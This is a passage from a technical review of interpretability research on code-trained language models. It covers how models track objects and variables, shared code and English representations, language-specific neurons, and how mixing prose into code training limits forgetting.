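The shortcut fails when an instruction names the wrong box. In one of Tang and colleagues' tests, a pill is in Box 0 and a hat is in Box 3. The text continues "Remove the hat from Box 0", and the model must then say what Box 3 contains. Box 0 has no hat, so the hat should still be in Box 3. But the model attaches a removal tag to "hat", and the tag suppresses the right answer when the model looks up Box 3. CodeLlama-13B failed to answer "hat" in 84% of such texts and Llama 3.1 70B in 49%.

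Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three tests, including this one. They also tried to repair the failures by erasing the removal tag. The table gives the share of texts in which the model wrongly left out the object, and the share of those failures that the best single-layer repair corrected.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: failures | Repaired | Llama 3.1 70B: failures | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
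| The text removes a hat from a box that has no hat | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The text removes a peach and later puts it into a box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

A human reader might also hesitate over the hat, since someone who says "Remove the hat from Box 0" may have named the wrong box. The test with two pills has no such ambiguity, and both models still failed it often. The repairs are good evidence that the tag causes most of the failures in the first two situations. They worked less well for the returning peach in CodeLlama-13B, probably because the model also has to identify which operation came last. The 50% for Llama 3.1 70B in that row is based on only a handful of failures.

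Ordinary tests can easily miss this weakness. Drożdż and Heilbron used only stories in which people pick up objects and put them down elsewhere, so a high score on those stories doesn't show that a model would handle the hat correctly.

### Choosing between old and new values

A model that assembles its answer at the end must pick out the current value while every earlier one is still in its context. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by repeatedly changing a variable's value. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, was nearly perfect when the value never changed, even in long texts, but made more mistakes as old values accumulated. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were earlier values of the same variable.

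In dialogues about people's changing preferences, a probe at the end of the prompt gave the current value an average probability of about 85% even when the model answered with an old one. Attention heads, particularly in the late layers, gave more weight to old values in these failures than in correct answers. In a small Pythia model, Guo and colleagues changed the signal that attention heads use to find the latest update. This fixed 93% of the failures when the question came immediately after the update, but only 9% when the rest of the dialogue, which included another mention of the old value, came in between.

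Larger models fail in the same way when they have more operations to track. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs with 2,048 operations and let them reason before answering. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state in 9 of 40 cases and Opus 4.8 in 18, although nine of Opus 4.8's responses reached the length limit. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when the prompt stated the current state.

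These experiments are closer to reassigning a variable than anything in the original boxes task, but they don't involve variable scope, so a model could pass them by always using the latest value.

### How the result of a program takes shape

For programs, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, followed the right answer through the layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Alibaba made the Qwen2.5-Coder family by training its general Qwen2.5 models further, mostly on code. Each prompt contains a short Python program and an unfinished comment, and the answer is always a single digit. Here is a simplified example:

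```python
a, b = 3, 4
for i in range(4):
    a, b = b, a + 1
# The value of a is "
```

The loop changes the pair from (3, 4) to (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and finally (5, 6), so the answer is 5.

Chen and colleagues applied two measures to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, layer by layer:

- **Availability.** A probe can read the right digit from the vector.
- **Readiness.** The model's own remaining layers can turn the vector into the right digit without access to the program. To test this, the researchers copied the vector into the same layer of a second run that contained only the unfinished comment. They subtracted the scores that the comment produces by itself, since it strongly favours the digit 1.

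Chen and colleagues counted an answer as usable from the first layer at which both tests gave the right digit. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, that layer came on average 10.7 layers after the probe first succeeded. The start of this gap is uncertain because a probe that is right by luck in one early layer counts as a success, but the average gap was still about 10 layers when they required three correct layers in a row.

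A separate transfer test supports the idea that something changes at the layer where the answer becomes usable. The researchers copied the vector into a neutral prompt about a variable called x and let the model choose any token as its answer. With vectors from two to eight layers before that layer, the model gave the right digit in 5% of the value-tracking programs, 17% of the conditionals and 10% of the loops. With vectors from the layer itself, the figures rose to 32%, 44% and 20%. The change is therefore real, but most vectors still failed, so a "usable" answer is not necessarily a finished one.

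The programs fall into six groups. In the value-tracking group, a number passes through functions or containers unchanged, so these programs most closely match looking up an object in a box. The depths in the table are averages over 16 models. The outcomes are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and exclude the few programs in which the probe never found the answer.

| Program | Depth at which the answer becomes usable | Becomes usable, final answer right | Becomes usable, final answer wrong | Never becomes usable |
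|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value tracking | 52% | 71% | 14% | 15% |
| Conditional | 50% | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| Loop | 42% | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| The same loop written out line by line | 43% | 28% | 27% | 45% |
| Nested function calls | 48% | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| Arithmetic | 45% | 26% | 36% | 38% |

The earlier figure for loops averages only the programs whose answer became usable, so it doesn't mean that loops are easier. The model usually succeeds when it only has to pass on a value or choose a branch, and does much worse when it has to update values repeatedly. With function calls, success fell from 61% for a single call to 2.5% for three nested ones, mainly because fewer answers became usable. Answers that never met the definition of usable were sometimes still right, 41% of the time in value tracking, so the measures miss some routes to a correct answer.

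Chen and colleagues examined why a loop is harder for a model to follow when it is written out. They took pairs of programs with the same updates to two variables and copied the outputs of two late feed-forward layers from the loop version into the written-out version. This closed 83% of the gap between the versions in the right answer's score, but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying the attention output of one of these layers closed 11% of the gap and corrected none. In this case, a search limited to attention heads would have missed most of the difference.

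The written-out version also looks more like a boxes text, with one explicit instruction after another. The model's advantage on loops therefore seems specific to a form of code rather than a general gain in following instructions in order. This interpretation is tentative because Chen and colleagues used no English stories.

### The same programs before and after code training

Chen and colleagues also ran the tests on the general Qwen2.5 models. The two models in each pair have the same size and a common origin, so they make a much better comparison than Code Llama and Llama 3.1. Specialised training generally led to more right answers, with larger gains on loops and function calls than on value tracking and conditionals. The interval between availability and readiness appeared in both families, as in every other model tested. This pattern fits a model that could already retrieve values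 before specialising and then became better at calculating new ones, but similar stages don't prove that both models use the same components.

One result hints that code training changes which components are involved. Sometimes a model ranks the right digit highest in its middle layers but a wrong one highest near the end. Chen and colleagues attributed 67% of these reversals to attention in the general Qwen2.5 models and 51% in Qwen2.5-Coder, and the rest to feed-forward layers. These averages cover different sets of model sizes, so the difference may have little to do with code.

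### What the code-trained model has in common with general ones

CodeLlama-13B handles changes in a story much as general models do. It assembles the answer after the question, finds objects by their position in the text, and suppresses removed objects everywhere. Its failure rate differs from that of Llama 3.1 70B, but the difference can't be attributed to training on code, because Llama 3.1 70B is more than five times larger and belongs to a later generation.

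Llama 2 13B, the direct parent of CodeLlama-13B, provides a better comparison for the removal tag. Tang and colleagues repeated the ranking test on it and found that removing an object from an irrelevant box lowered that object's rank there too. Mistral 7B showed the same effect, but Llama 2 7B did not show it clearly. Tang and colleagues describe these models as having no code in their pretraining, although Llama 2's data included some. Still, Llama 2 13B showed the effect without Code Llama's further training, so that training is unlikely to have created it. The test measured only the model's output, and Tang and colleagues did not look for the tag inside Llama 2 or test Llama 2 on the texts about the hat.

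A global tag is also not what one would expect a model to learn from executing code. Consider a program version of the hat example:

```python
box0 = {"pill"}
box3 = {"hat"}
box0.discard("hat")
print(box3)
```

`discard` applies only to `box0`, so the third line has no effect and the program prints `{'hat'}`. A model that had learned this rule and applied it to English would leave the hat in Box 3. The most natural inference is that Code Llama reused a flawed prose shortcut from its parent model, and that hundreds of billions of tokens of code did not replace it.

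A weakness of the inference is that most source files don't record what each variable contains after each line, so a model can learn to predict code without learning to run it. Some models train on records of these values. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes one, called CWM, that reliably predicts the execution of Python programs line by line. A model like that would be a fairer test of whether learning to execute programs changes how a model follows a story.

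It is also uncertain whether large code models keep a running record as they read programs, because Chen and colleagues examined only the last token, after the prompt had named the variable. The small transformer that Wu and colleagues trained on artificial programs carried values forward from line to line before it reached the question, so at least some training on programs can produce part of such a record. The results from CodeLlama-13B may not explain Code Llama's better scores on the boxes task, because Kim and colleagues gave each model two worked examples, while Tang and colleagues mostly gave none and found signs that worked examples can change the mechanism.

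A direct test would give Llama 2 13B and CodeLlama-13B the hat example in English and in Python. The English test should also use the wording "From Box 0, remove the hat", because `box0.discard("hat")` names the box first, so a tag at "hat" could depend on the box. If CodeLlama-13B included the hat in its answer for Python but omitted it for both English wordings, it would have learned a rule for programs that it does not apply to prose.

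## Neurons and representations that code and English share

Experiments on boxes and variables follow one task at a time, while other researchers compare a model's internal activity on code and on English more broadly. Some check whether a piece of code produces vectors similar to those for English words with a related meaning, and others look for neurons that respond to both kinds of text or only to one. If continued pretraining on code built mostly separate machinery, the vectors for code and English should become less similar, and fewer neurons should respond to both. Several of the studies used Code Llama or another code-specialised model, but none of them also tested the general model it came from, so they are better evidence of what a model is like after code training than of what the training changed.

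### English words in the middle of Python

A common way to find out what a vector in a middle layer represents is the logit lens. A model normally converts only its final residual stream into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies that conversion to an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the result is

p = softmax(O h),

where h is the residual stream at one token, O is a matrix with one output vector for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The most probable tokens give a rough reading of the vector. In early layers the reading is often unintelligible. A vector can also lie close to a word that has no influence on what the model does next, so *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) treats such readings as suggestive rather than causal evidence.

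In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to argue that models have a shared space, or semantic hub, where inputs with similar meanings produce similar vectors whatever their language or format. The lens tends to decode these vectors into words from the dominant training language. When Llama 3, a mainly English model, processed Chinese text, its middle layers were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself, and only the final layers were closer to the Chinese word. The pattern was reversed in Baichuan 2, a mainly Chinese model, where English text passed through a stage closer to Chinese.

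Their evidence on code is much thinner. It consists of two patterns in short Python exercises and one intervention, all in Llama 2.

The first pattern appears in lists such as `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]`. After a comma, the next token should be another value, but in the middle layers the lens gave "and" a higher probability than the token that actually followed, on average over 6,923 commas. "And" was also more probable than "or" or "not". It is a Python keyword, but Python doesn't allow it right after a comma, so the likelier source is English, where "and" often comes before the last item in a list.

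The second pattern concerns the values that a programmer passes to a function. For example, `range(0, n)` passes a start and an end. Just before each of 540 such values, the representations in the early and middle layers were closer to the name of the value's role, such as "end", than to the expression that came next. This is weaker evidence of a link to English, because names like "end" are common in code and Llama 2's training data included plenty of code.

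Wu and colleagues intervened on 159 calls that give `range` only an end, such as `range(n)`. They added the output vector for "start" and subtracted the one for "end" at the opening bracket in layer 17. When this change was large enough, Llama 2 wrote the longer form `range(0, n)` in up to 67% of cases. The later layers evidently respond to this direction when the model writes code, though the experiment can't show whether the model learned the direction's meaning from prose or from programs.

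Wu and colleagues could also compare whole Chinese sentences with their translations. They had no equivalent test for code, because exact English versions of Python programs are hard to obtain, and functions matched their descriptions too loosely to produce similar vectors. The evidence that the hub includes code therefore comes from a few words. If the hub does include code, Llama 2 connected parts of Python to English before Code Llama's further training began.

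### Translation between programming languages

The words in the hub match the dominant training language, so a model trained further on code might start to use words from code there instead. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues) examines which words appear in the middle layers of CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, a newer general model.

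The researchers had the models translate code between seven programming languages, in all 42 directions. Each prompt contained four short examples with their translations, then a fifth snippet to translate. The models predicted the translation one token at a time, and the researchers replaced each prediction with the correct token so that a mistake couldn't affect later predictions. At every layer, they took the ten most probable tokens according to the logit lens and looked them up in an English word list and in lists of keywords from 22 programming languages.

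Both kinds of word had low probability in the first half of the layers. From about layer 15 they became more probable, and for a while were more likely than the correct next token. Their probability fell again towards the last layers. In one example, CodeLlama was translating a loop from Java into Rust, which writes a range of numbers with two dots. The model's middle layers produced "interval", "range", "until" and "ten", none of which is a keyword in either language.

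English words were the most common in both models, ahead of the keywords of all the programming languages combined. They remained the most common in Code Llama's middle layers even after training on half a trillion tokens of mostly code. However, the count favours English, because English has far more words than any programming language has keywords, and words such as "if" and "return" are both. Some of the English may also come from comments and variable names in code rather than from the prose that Llama 2 learned first.

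The next measure was an alignment score, which tests whether programs that do the same thing produce similar vectors. Kargaran and colleagues had 581 snippets in all seven languages. For each pair of languages, the score is

(1/n) Σᵢ 1[cᵢᵢ > every cᵢⱼ and cⱼᵢ with j ≠ i],

where cᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between snippet i in one language and snippet j in the other, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. In words, the score is the share of snippets that match their own translation better than they match anything else. If this is true of 400 of the 581, the score is 0.69.

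Alignment rose through most of the network and averaged about 0.9 shortly before the final layer. C# matched the other languages best overall, followed closely by its relatives and Java, while Python matched them least. Llama 3.1 scored higher than CodeLlama on every pair, so a model doesn't have to specialise in code to represent equivalent programs in similar ways. Some of the alignment may also come from the variable names, which are the same in all seven versions of each program.

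That comparison did not include English, but Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, compared code with English descriptions of the same programming problems. They also found two distortions in studies of this kind. One is that a model's vectors tend to point in much the same direction whatever the input. In CodeLlama 7B, the average cosine similarity between two randomly chosen programs was at least 0.74 (the maximum is 1) in every layer.

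Program length also distorted the comparison, because a language's apparent closeness to English depended heavily on how long its programs were. Solutions averaged about 280 characters in Python and 1,700 in Rust. The rank correlation between length and apparent closeness reached 0.88 in CodeLlama and 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A correlation of 1 would mean that length alone predicted the order of the languages.

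Diera and colleagues corrected for both problems by subtracting the average vector and comparing only programs of 200 to 800 characters. High-level scripting languages were then closest to English. In a separate test that matched English descriptions to programs through a third language, Ruby and Python worked best as the third language. No single programming language was at the centre of the others. The connection between code and English in these models therefore seems real but uneven across programming languages, and a result for Python may not apply to Rust or C.

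### Neurons that respond to one language

Similar vectors could still come from different neurons. Kargaran and colleagues therefore gave both models English Wikipedia articles and code in eleven languages from GitHub, and recorded how often each neuron was active. Suppose a neuron is active on a share p of the tokens in each language. Dividing each share by the sum over all twelve languages gives proportions q that add up to 1. The neuron's score is the entropy of these proportions:

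H = −Σ q ln q.

A low score means that the neuron's activity is concentrated in a few languages.

| Where the neuron is active | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only on Python | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| Equally on Python and English | −2 × ½ ln ½ = ln 2 | 0.69 |
| Equally on all eleven programming languages, never on English | ln 11 | 2.40 |
| Equally on all twelve languages | ln 12 | 2.48 |

The score ignores how active a neuron is overall, so a neuron that fired on only a handful of Python tokens would also get 0. To exclude these neurons, the researchers required a neuron to be active on more than about half of the tokens in at least one language. They selected equal numbers for each language, about 400 with the standard settings, from the neurons with the lowest scores. They then switched these neurons off and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in each language.

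In Llama 3.1, switching off the neurons chosen for a language mostly hurt that language more than the others, and the difference generally grew as more neurons were switched off. This pattern was less clear for C#, Java, C++ and HTML. In CodeLlama, switching off the neurons chosen for a programming language had little effect on that language. Switching off more than 12,500 sometimes hurt other languages more than the intended one. English was the only language in CodeLlama whose neurons clearly mattered more to it than to the others.

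Kargaran and colleagues suspect that this pattern arose because Code Llama's training after Llama 2 consisted mainly of code. Training on many programming languages at once might well lead a model to handle them with the same neurons. But comparing these two models can't prove it, because Code Llama was built from Llama 2, not Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 belongs to a later generation and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about six times as many as Llama 2 and Code Llama combined. It may even have been trained on more code than Code Llama. If code made up only 4% of its data, as it did for Llama 2, that would be 600 billion tokens, compared with roughly 500 billion for Code Llama over both rounds of training.

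The right comparison would be with Llama 2 7B. If programming languages already shared neurons in that model, the later training didn't cause the sharing. Kargaran and colleagues call for tests on other models, and they note that the results of the entropy method depend heavily on its thresholds.

The search can find neurons specific to English, but not neurons specific to code in general. As the table shows, a neuron that responds to every programming language but never to English scores 2.40, almost the same as a neuron that responds to everything, so the search would discard it as unspecific. Yet such neurons are what we would expect to find if code had separate machinery. Programming languages share neurons in CodeLlama, but they might share them with English too, or only with each other.

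The result for English suggests that the separation is at least partial, since some neurons in CodeLlama matter much more for Wikipedia articles than for code. These neurons could be for grammar or following a story, but they could equally be for dates, place names and other things that appear more often in encyclopedias than in programs.

### A second search for the same neurons

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, by Yin, Gu and Shen, found that the entropy method works badly for programming languages even in Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers switched off the 2,752 neurons the method selected for Python, the model solved 8% fewer Python problems than normal, but 36% fewer JavaScript problems. They suggest that the method errs because programming languages share constructs such as `for` and `while`.

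Their own score takes into account how much a neuron matters as well as how active it is:

score = average of |a| × |∂L/∂a|,

where a is the neuron's activation and L is the model's prediction error on a piece of code. The second factor measures how much the error would change if the activation changed slightly. Neurons count as specific to a language if their score for it is at least 1.5 times their score for any other.

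With this method, Yin and colleagues found much more specialised neurons in Llama 3.1. Switching off just 315 Go neurons cut the share of Go problems the model solved from 35% to 4%, while its Python score barely changed. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a code-specialised model, switching off 6,110 Go neurons cut the Go score from 71% to 4%, but the Python score only from 77% to 71%.

Programming languages can therefore still have neurons of their own in a model specialised for code. The pattern in CodeLlama may be specific to that model or to the entropy method. However, the separation is clearer for some languages than for others. In Qwen2.5-Coder, switching off 9,400 Python neurons lowered the Python score by 43%, but switching off as many random neurons lowered it by 29%.

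Yin and colleagues also identified neurons that were important for all five programming languages they tested. In Qwen2.5-Coder, these were 0.6% of all neurons, and without them the model solved no problems. Removing random sets of the same size reduced its scores by between half and two-thirds. These neurons would be the obvious place to look for machinery that code shares with English, but the study included no English text. They would probably be general-purpose neurons if switching them off also ruined the model's English, and good candidates for code-specific machinery if its English survived.

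A neuron that is clearly specific to one language may still have little to do with how a model reasons. Earlier work had shown that neurons specific to a human language strongly affect the text a model generates, but *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) reports that adjusting them improved performance on comprehension tasks in less-resourced languages by under one percentage point. A Go neuron could similarly help a model write Go's syntax without being part of a separate mechanism for tracking variables.

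### The same concepts in different layers

Wilam compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which different companies trained independently, to see how much of a model's internal organisation is determined by the material it learns and how much varies from model to model. For each of 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that use the concept and 50 that contain only its keyword. For the `for` loop, the first set contains real loops, and the second has the word "for" in strings, comments or variable names. The neurons that are active on every real loop, but not on every prompt with the bare word, form the circuit specific to the concept.

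The concepts with the most circuitry of this kind were largely the same in both models. The rank correlation between the models was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, where 0 would mean no relation. But the specific circuitry was clearest 12 to 13 layers later in Qwen2.5-Coder than in DeepSeek-Coder.

Qwen2.5-Coder inherited its weights from a general model, while DeepSeek trained this version of DeepSeek-Coder from scratch. The code concepts might appear later in Qwen because machinery for prose already occupied its earlier layers, but Wilam points out that a comparison of two models can't isolate the cause. The two models also differ in their data, their number of layers and much else.

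A list of the concepts a model represents is a poor test of whether code training reused existing circuits, because two models can have very similar lists and very different layouts. A code-specialised model should stay much closer to its parent because it starts from the same weights, but a before-and-after study would have to check this directly.

Most of the neurons that responded to a construct also responded to its keyword elsewhere. On average, 7% of the active neurons in Qwen2.5-Coder and 10% in DeepSeek-Coder were specific to the Python construct, compared with 20 to 22% for Rust. Part of this apparent sharing between words and program structure is automatic, because the method counts so many neurons as active, including nearly all of them in Qwen's late layers.

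The study also provides little evidence about prose, because even its prompts with bare keywords were code. Wilam ran ablations only on Qwen2.5-Coder and only for Python. Four constructs, including `import` and `while`, clearly depended on the neurons specific to them, but `break` did not.

### Layers trained on stories in models trained on code

Transplanting layers from one model into another is a more drastic test of whether their parts are compatible. Parra did this in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, after training 25 copies of GPT-2 small from random weights. Five were trained only on simple children's stories, and the other 20 on Python, C, assembly language or machine code, with five models for each. All 25 used the same vocabulary, so differences in how they split up text couldn't affect the results.

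Parra used an unusual test of success, which was how well the models' internal vectors for English sentences predicted the brain activity of people who had read the same sentences. On the dataset used for the transplants, the average correlation was 0.122 for the story models, 0.069 for the code models and 0.064 for untrained models, so training on code alone barely raised the correlation. The story models also had a clear advantage over the code models on a second dataset, but not on two others.

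Parra then copied layers from one story model into one model of each code type and measured the score at the tenth of the twelve layers. Copying all twelve layers didn't raise the scores, which stayed near 0.07 for three code models and fell to −0.01 for the assembly model. The layers were now identical to the story model's, but the vectors entering them still came from the code model's embeddings, the table that converts each token into its initial vector.

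When Parra also copied the embeddings, copying the first four layers was enough to reach the story model's level of 0.114. The later layers still came from the code model, so they must at least have preserved the relevant information, perhaps because the residual stream carried it past them.

In a further experiment, Parra briefly trained only the code models' embeddings, keeping all the layers fixed. Training on stories raised the average score by 0.028, while the same amount of training on each model's own kind of code raised it by 0.002. Layers that had learned only from code could therefore handle English somewhat better once the embeddings had been trained on stories, though they still fell short of the story model.

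The transplant may have failed because the story layers needed their input in a different format, so the failure doesn't prove that they contained nothing a code model could use. Researchers can test for this with a learned stitch, a small trained layer that translates one model's vectors into the other's format, but Parra did not use one. Brain activity during reading is a very indirect measure of whether a model can track a variable or an object.

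Parra's experiment serves only as a contrast to continued pretraining, because its story and code models never shared weights. Code Llama started from Llama 2's weights, so its embeddings and layers initially matched each other and those of Llama 2. The internal formats of these two models should therefore stay much more compatible than those of Parra's models. Prakash and colleagues patched activations between Llama-7B and its fine-tuned versions without a translation step, which supports this expectation. However, their models had much less further training than Code Llama.

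Features can also survive instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's vectors into a few active features out of a very large set. They looked for features linked to whether the model was about to write a correct Python program. In the base model, amplifying one of these features fixed 4.0% of wrong programs but broke 14.7% of correct ones. After instruction tuning, amplifying the same feature still fixed 2.9% of wrong programs.

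A second feature, which signals errors, had an F1 score of 0.82 before instruction tuning and 0.77 afterwards. F1 combines the share of errors a detector catches with the share of its detections that are correct. The base model failed about 70% of the problems, so a detector that called every program wrong would also have scored about 0.82. The fixes are therefore better evidence that features survived instruction tuning. They make it more plausible that features for prose survive training on code, but they don't test it, because they concern instruction tuning and a skill with code.

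### Similar vectors and separate processing

Most of this research finds that code and English, or several programming languages, produce similar activity somewhere in a model. It would be easy to read that as proof that the model processes them in the same way. A simple network shows why it isn't. Suppose that a network computes

h = Ax, and then y = Bh,

where x is the input, h is the internal vector and y is the output. Two networks with the same A and different B have identical internal vectors for every input and can give completely different answers. They can also have different A and different B and still give the same answers, because B can undo whatever A changes. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show mathematically for networks of this type that similar representations don't guarantee similar functions, or the reverse. The freedom is smaller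 in networks that have to withstand noise in their weights, which need representations suited to the task.

The same thing can happen inside one language model. The vectors for "x = 5" and "Box F contains the apple" might lie close together in layer 15 because both express that something has a value, while different heads in layer 20 read each one. The logit lens and the alignment score would both show sharing, even though the model used separate heads to look up the two values.

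In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) provide some evidence that this gap matters in practice. They compared general models on 800 questions about mathematics, science and everyday situations, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two models arrange the questions in the same way. Similarity averaged 0.875 in the earlier layers and 0.274 in the later ones, where the models turn what they have read into an answer. As one control, they compared networks with random weights, which resembled each other more than trained models did (0.864 against 0.612). Some of the similarity therefore comes from the architecture rather than from training.

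Usama and Chang also trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model's answer would be right. The probe worked to some extent on the other models, but deleting the information it relied on changed only 1.5 to 5.5% of answers. They compared different models rather than code and English in a single model, so the result doesn't measure how much Code Llama shares between the two. It does show that a high similarity score in the middle layers is weak evidence about the steps that follow.

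Finding that a model uses the same component on both code and English would be stronger evidence, but not conclusive. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes an attention head in GPT-2 small that copies the right name in two versions of the sentence about Mary and John, but responds to quite different input signals depending on which name comes first. A component used on both a story and a program could likewise respond to different signals in each.

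Interventions avoid much of this difficulty because they test what the later layers do with a vector. The `range` experiment comes closest to such a test among the comparisons of code with English. It shows that a direction associated with the words "start" and "end" affects how Llama 2 writes a function call. This is good evidence that the model uses some of the same machinery for words and code, but it covers only one function in a model that had not yet been specialised for code.

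## What code-specialised models gain and lose, and how far their weights move

Companies that train a general model further on code usually publish a report on the training mixture and the model's test scores. These reports show how much prose was included in the further training and give some idea of whether the model got worse at English, but they don't cover circuits. Many of the models are also public, so researchers can subtract the original weights from the new ones to measure how far training moved them.

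### Training mixtures

The recipes below come from Rozière and colleagues, *DeepSeek-Coder*, *CodeGemma* and, for Alibaba's models, Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024) in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*.

| Model | Starting model | Further tokens | Code | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | Llama 2 | 500 billion (70B model: 1 trillion) | 85% | 8% text about code, 7% general prose |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.5 | DeepSeek LLM 7B | 2 trillion | 70% | 10% Markdown files and Stack Exchange, 7% text about code, 7% text about mathematics, 6% general Chinese and English |
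| CodeGemma 7B | Gemma 7B | 500 billion | 80% | 20% natural language |
| CodeGemma 2B | Gemma 2B | 500 billion (later version: 1 trillion) | 100% | none |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Qwen2.5 | 5.5 trillion | 70% | 20% general text, 10% mathematics |

Qwen2.5-Coder had 11 times as much further training as most Code Llama models. The shares in its row apply to the first 5.2 trillion tokens. The remaining 300 billion or so were mainly long code samples from whole software projects.

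This training improved the models' programming. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, Llama 2 7B solved 12% at the first attempt and Code Llama 7B solved 34%. In the 70-billion-parameter versions, the share rose from 31% to 53%. The gain from Gemma 7B to CodeGemma 7B was smaller, from 32% to 45%, but Gemma 7B started from a higher score than Llama 2 7B.

Newer specialised models can start from much larger general ones and add reinforcement learning. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, continued training Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, on a mixture dominated by code. The training used texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then texts of up to 256,000. After a short round of fine-tuning, Cursor trained the model on realistic programming tasks, rewarding good solutions. The report does not give the number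 of tokens or the share of prose.

When choosing a base model for Composer 2, Cursor compared three open models on their knowledge of programming, their ability to predict Cursor's own code, and a state-tracking test. In that test, which resembles the boxes task for entity tracking, a model reads a long series of edits to a file and has to reproduce the final version. The score is the average distance in characters from the correct file, so lower is better. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 66, Kimi K2.5 86 and GLM-5 92. Cursor still chose Kimi, which knew the most about programming and ran efficiently on the company's systems. The published results cover the candidates and several commercial models but not Composer 2, so they can't show whether training on code improved its tracking.

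Composer 2 scored 61% on Cursor's own programming benchmark, compared with 36% for Kimi K2.5. This gain combines the effects of continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. To study continued pretraining, Cursor trained a smaller Qwen model on code for three different lengths of time, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. Versions that predicted code better also earned higher rewards afterwards, so continued pretraining did contribute to the higher rewards.

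### Comparisons of ordinary language

Giving a model the same natural-language tests before and after code training is the obvious way to measure what it loses. The developers instead mainly compare the code-trained model with other models, or with versions that have also had chat training.

| Model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama, chat version | Llama 2, chat version | Similar helpfulness |
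| DeepSeek-Coder 1.5 | An earlier DeepSeek-Coder trained from scratch | Better on all five language tests |
| CodeGemma 7B | Gemma 7B after instruction tuning | Most language ability retained |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Other code models | Generally better than models of similar size |

Code Llama's helpfulness scores are weak evidence that its language ability survived the code training. Rozière and colleagues measured helpfulness with an automatic scorer built for Llama 2, and they warn readers to treat the result with caution. They also trained the chat version of Code Llama on the same kind of conversations as Llama 2's chat version, which could have restored abilities that the code training damaged.

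*DeepSeek-Coder* gives the most detailed figures. The older model in its comparison trained on 2 trillion tokens, of which 87% were code, 10% English text related to code and 3% Chinese text. Version 1.5 continued its parent model's training for the same number of tokens.

| Test | From scratch | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short Python problems) | 60.6% | 60.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 36.6% | 49.1% |
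| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 53.8% | 69.9% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 57.1% | 63.8% |

Version 1.5 was much better at language and almost as good at programming. It evidently kept some of what its parent had learned from prose, though the natural-language text in its own training mixture must have helped too. We can't tell how much it lost without the parent's scores.

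*DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) reports that a later model, trained on a further 6 trillion tokens, kept general language performance comparable to that of its parent, DeepSeek-V2. Developers therefore broadly agree that a good mixture of training data limits the damage, but they have an interest in saying so, and "comparable" could include a loss of a few points.

### Why developers keep prose in the mixture

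Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train only on new material, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. When the training text is all code, an update that makes the model worse at English raises the training error only if it also makes the model worse at code. When some batches contain prose, the update also raises the error on those batches, and later updates correct the damage.

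Rozière and colleagues included general prose for this reason. It made up only 7% of the mixture, but that was still 35 billion tokens, drawn from a collection so large that training used only about 1% of it. Their early experiments also suggested that prose improved results on MBPP, whose problems are described in English. Hui and colleagues took their general text from Qwen2.5's training data and removed any code from it, so it didn't overlap with the code part of the mixture.

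They also tried three mixtures for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Code / text / mathematics | Common coding tests | BigCodeBench (coding) | GSM8K (mathematics) | MMLU | C-Eval (Chinese exams) | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 49.8 | 40.3 | 23.8 | 42.8 | 35.9 | 58.3 |
| 85 / 10 / 5 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 52.5 | 56.8 | 57.1 | 70.0 |
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 48.3 | 38.3 | 64.5 | 62.9 | 64.0 | 73.5 |

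Hui and colleagues write that the mixture with 70% code outperformed the others, including those with more code. It had the best overall average, but training on code alone gave slightly better results on both coding measures. The code-only model scored lower than the 70% model by 20 points on MMLU, 15 on HellaSwag and 41 on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. This gap may not all be forgetting, because the models trained on mixtures could also learn new things from the text and mathematics.

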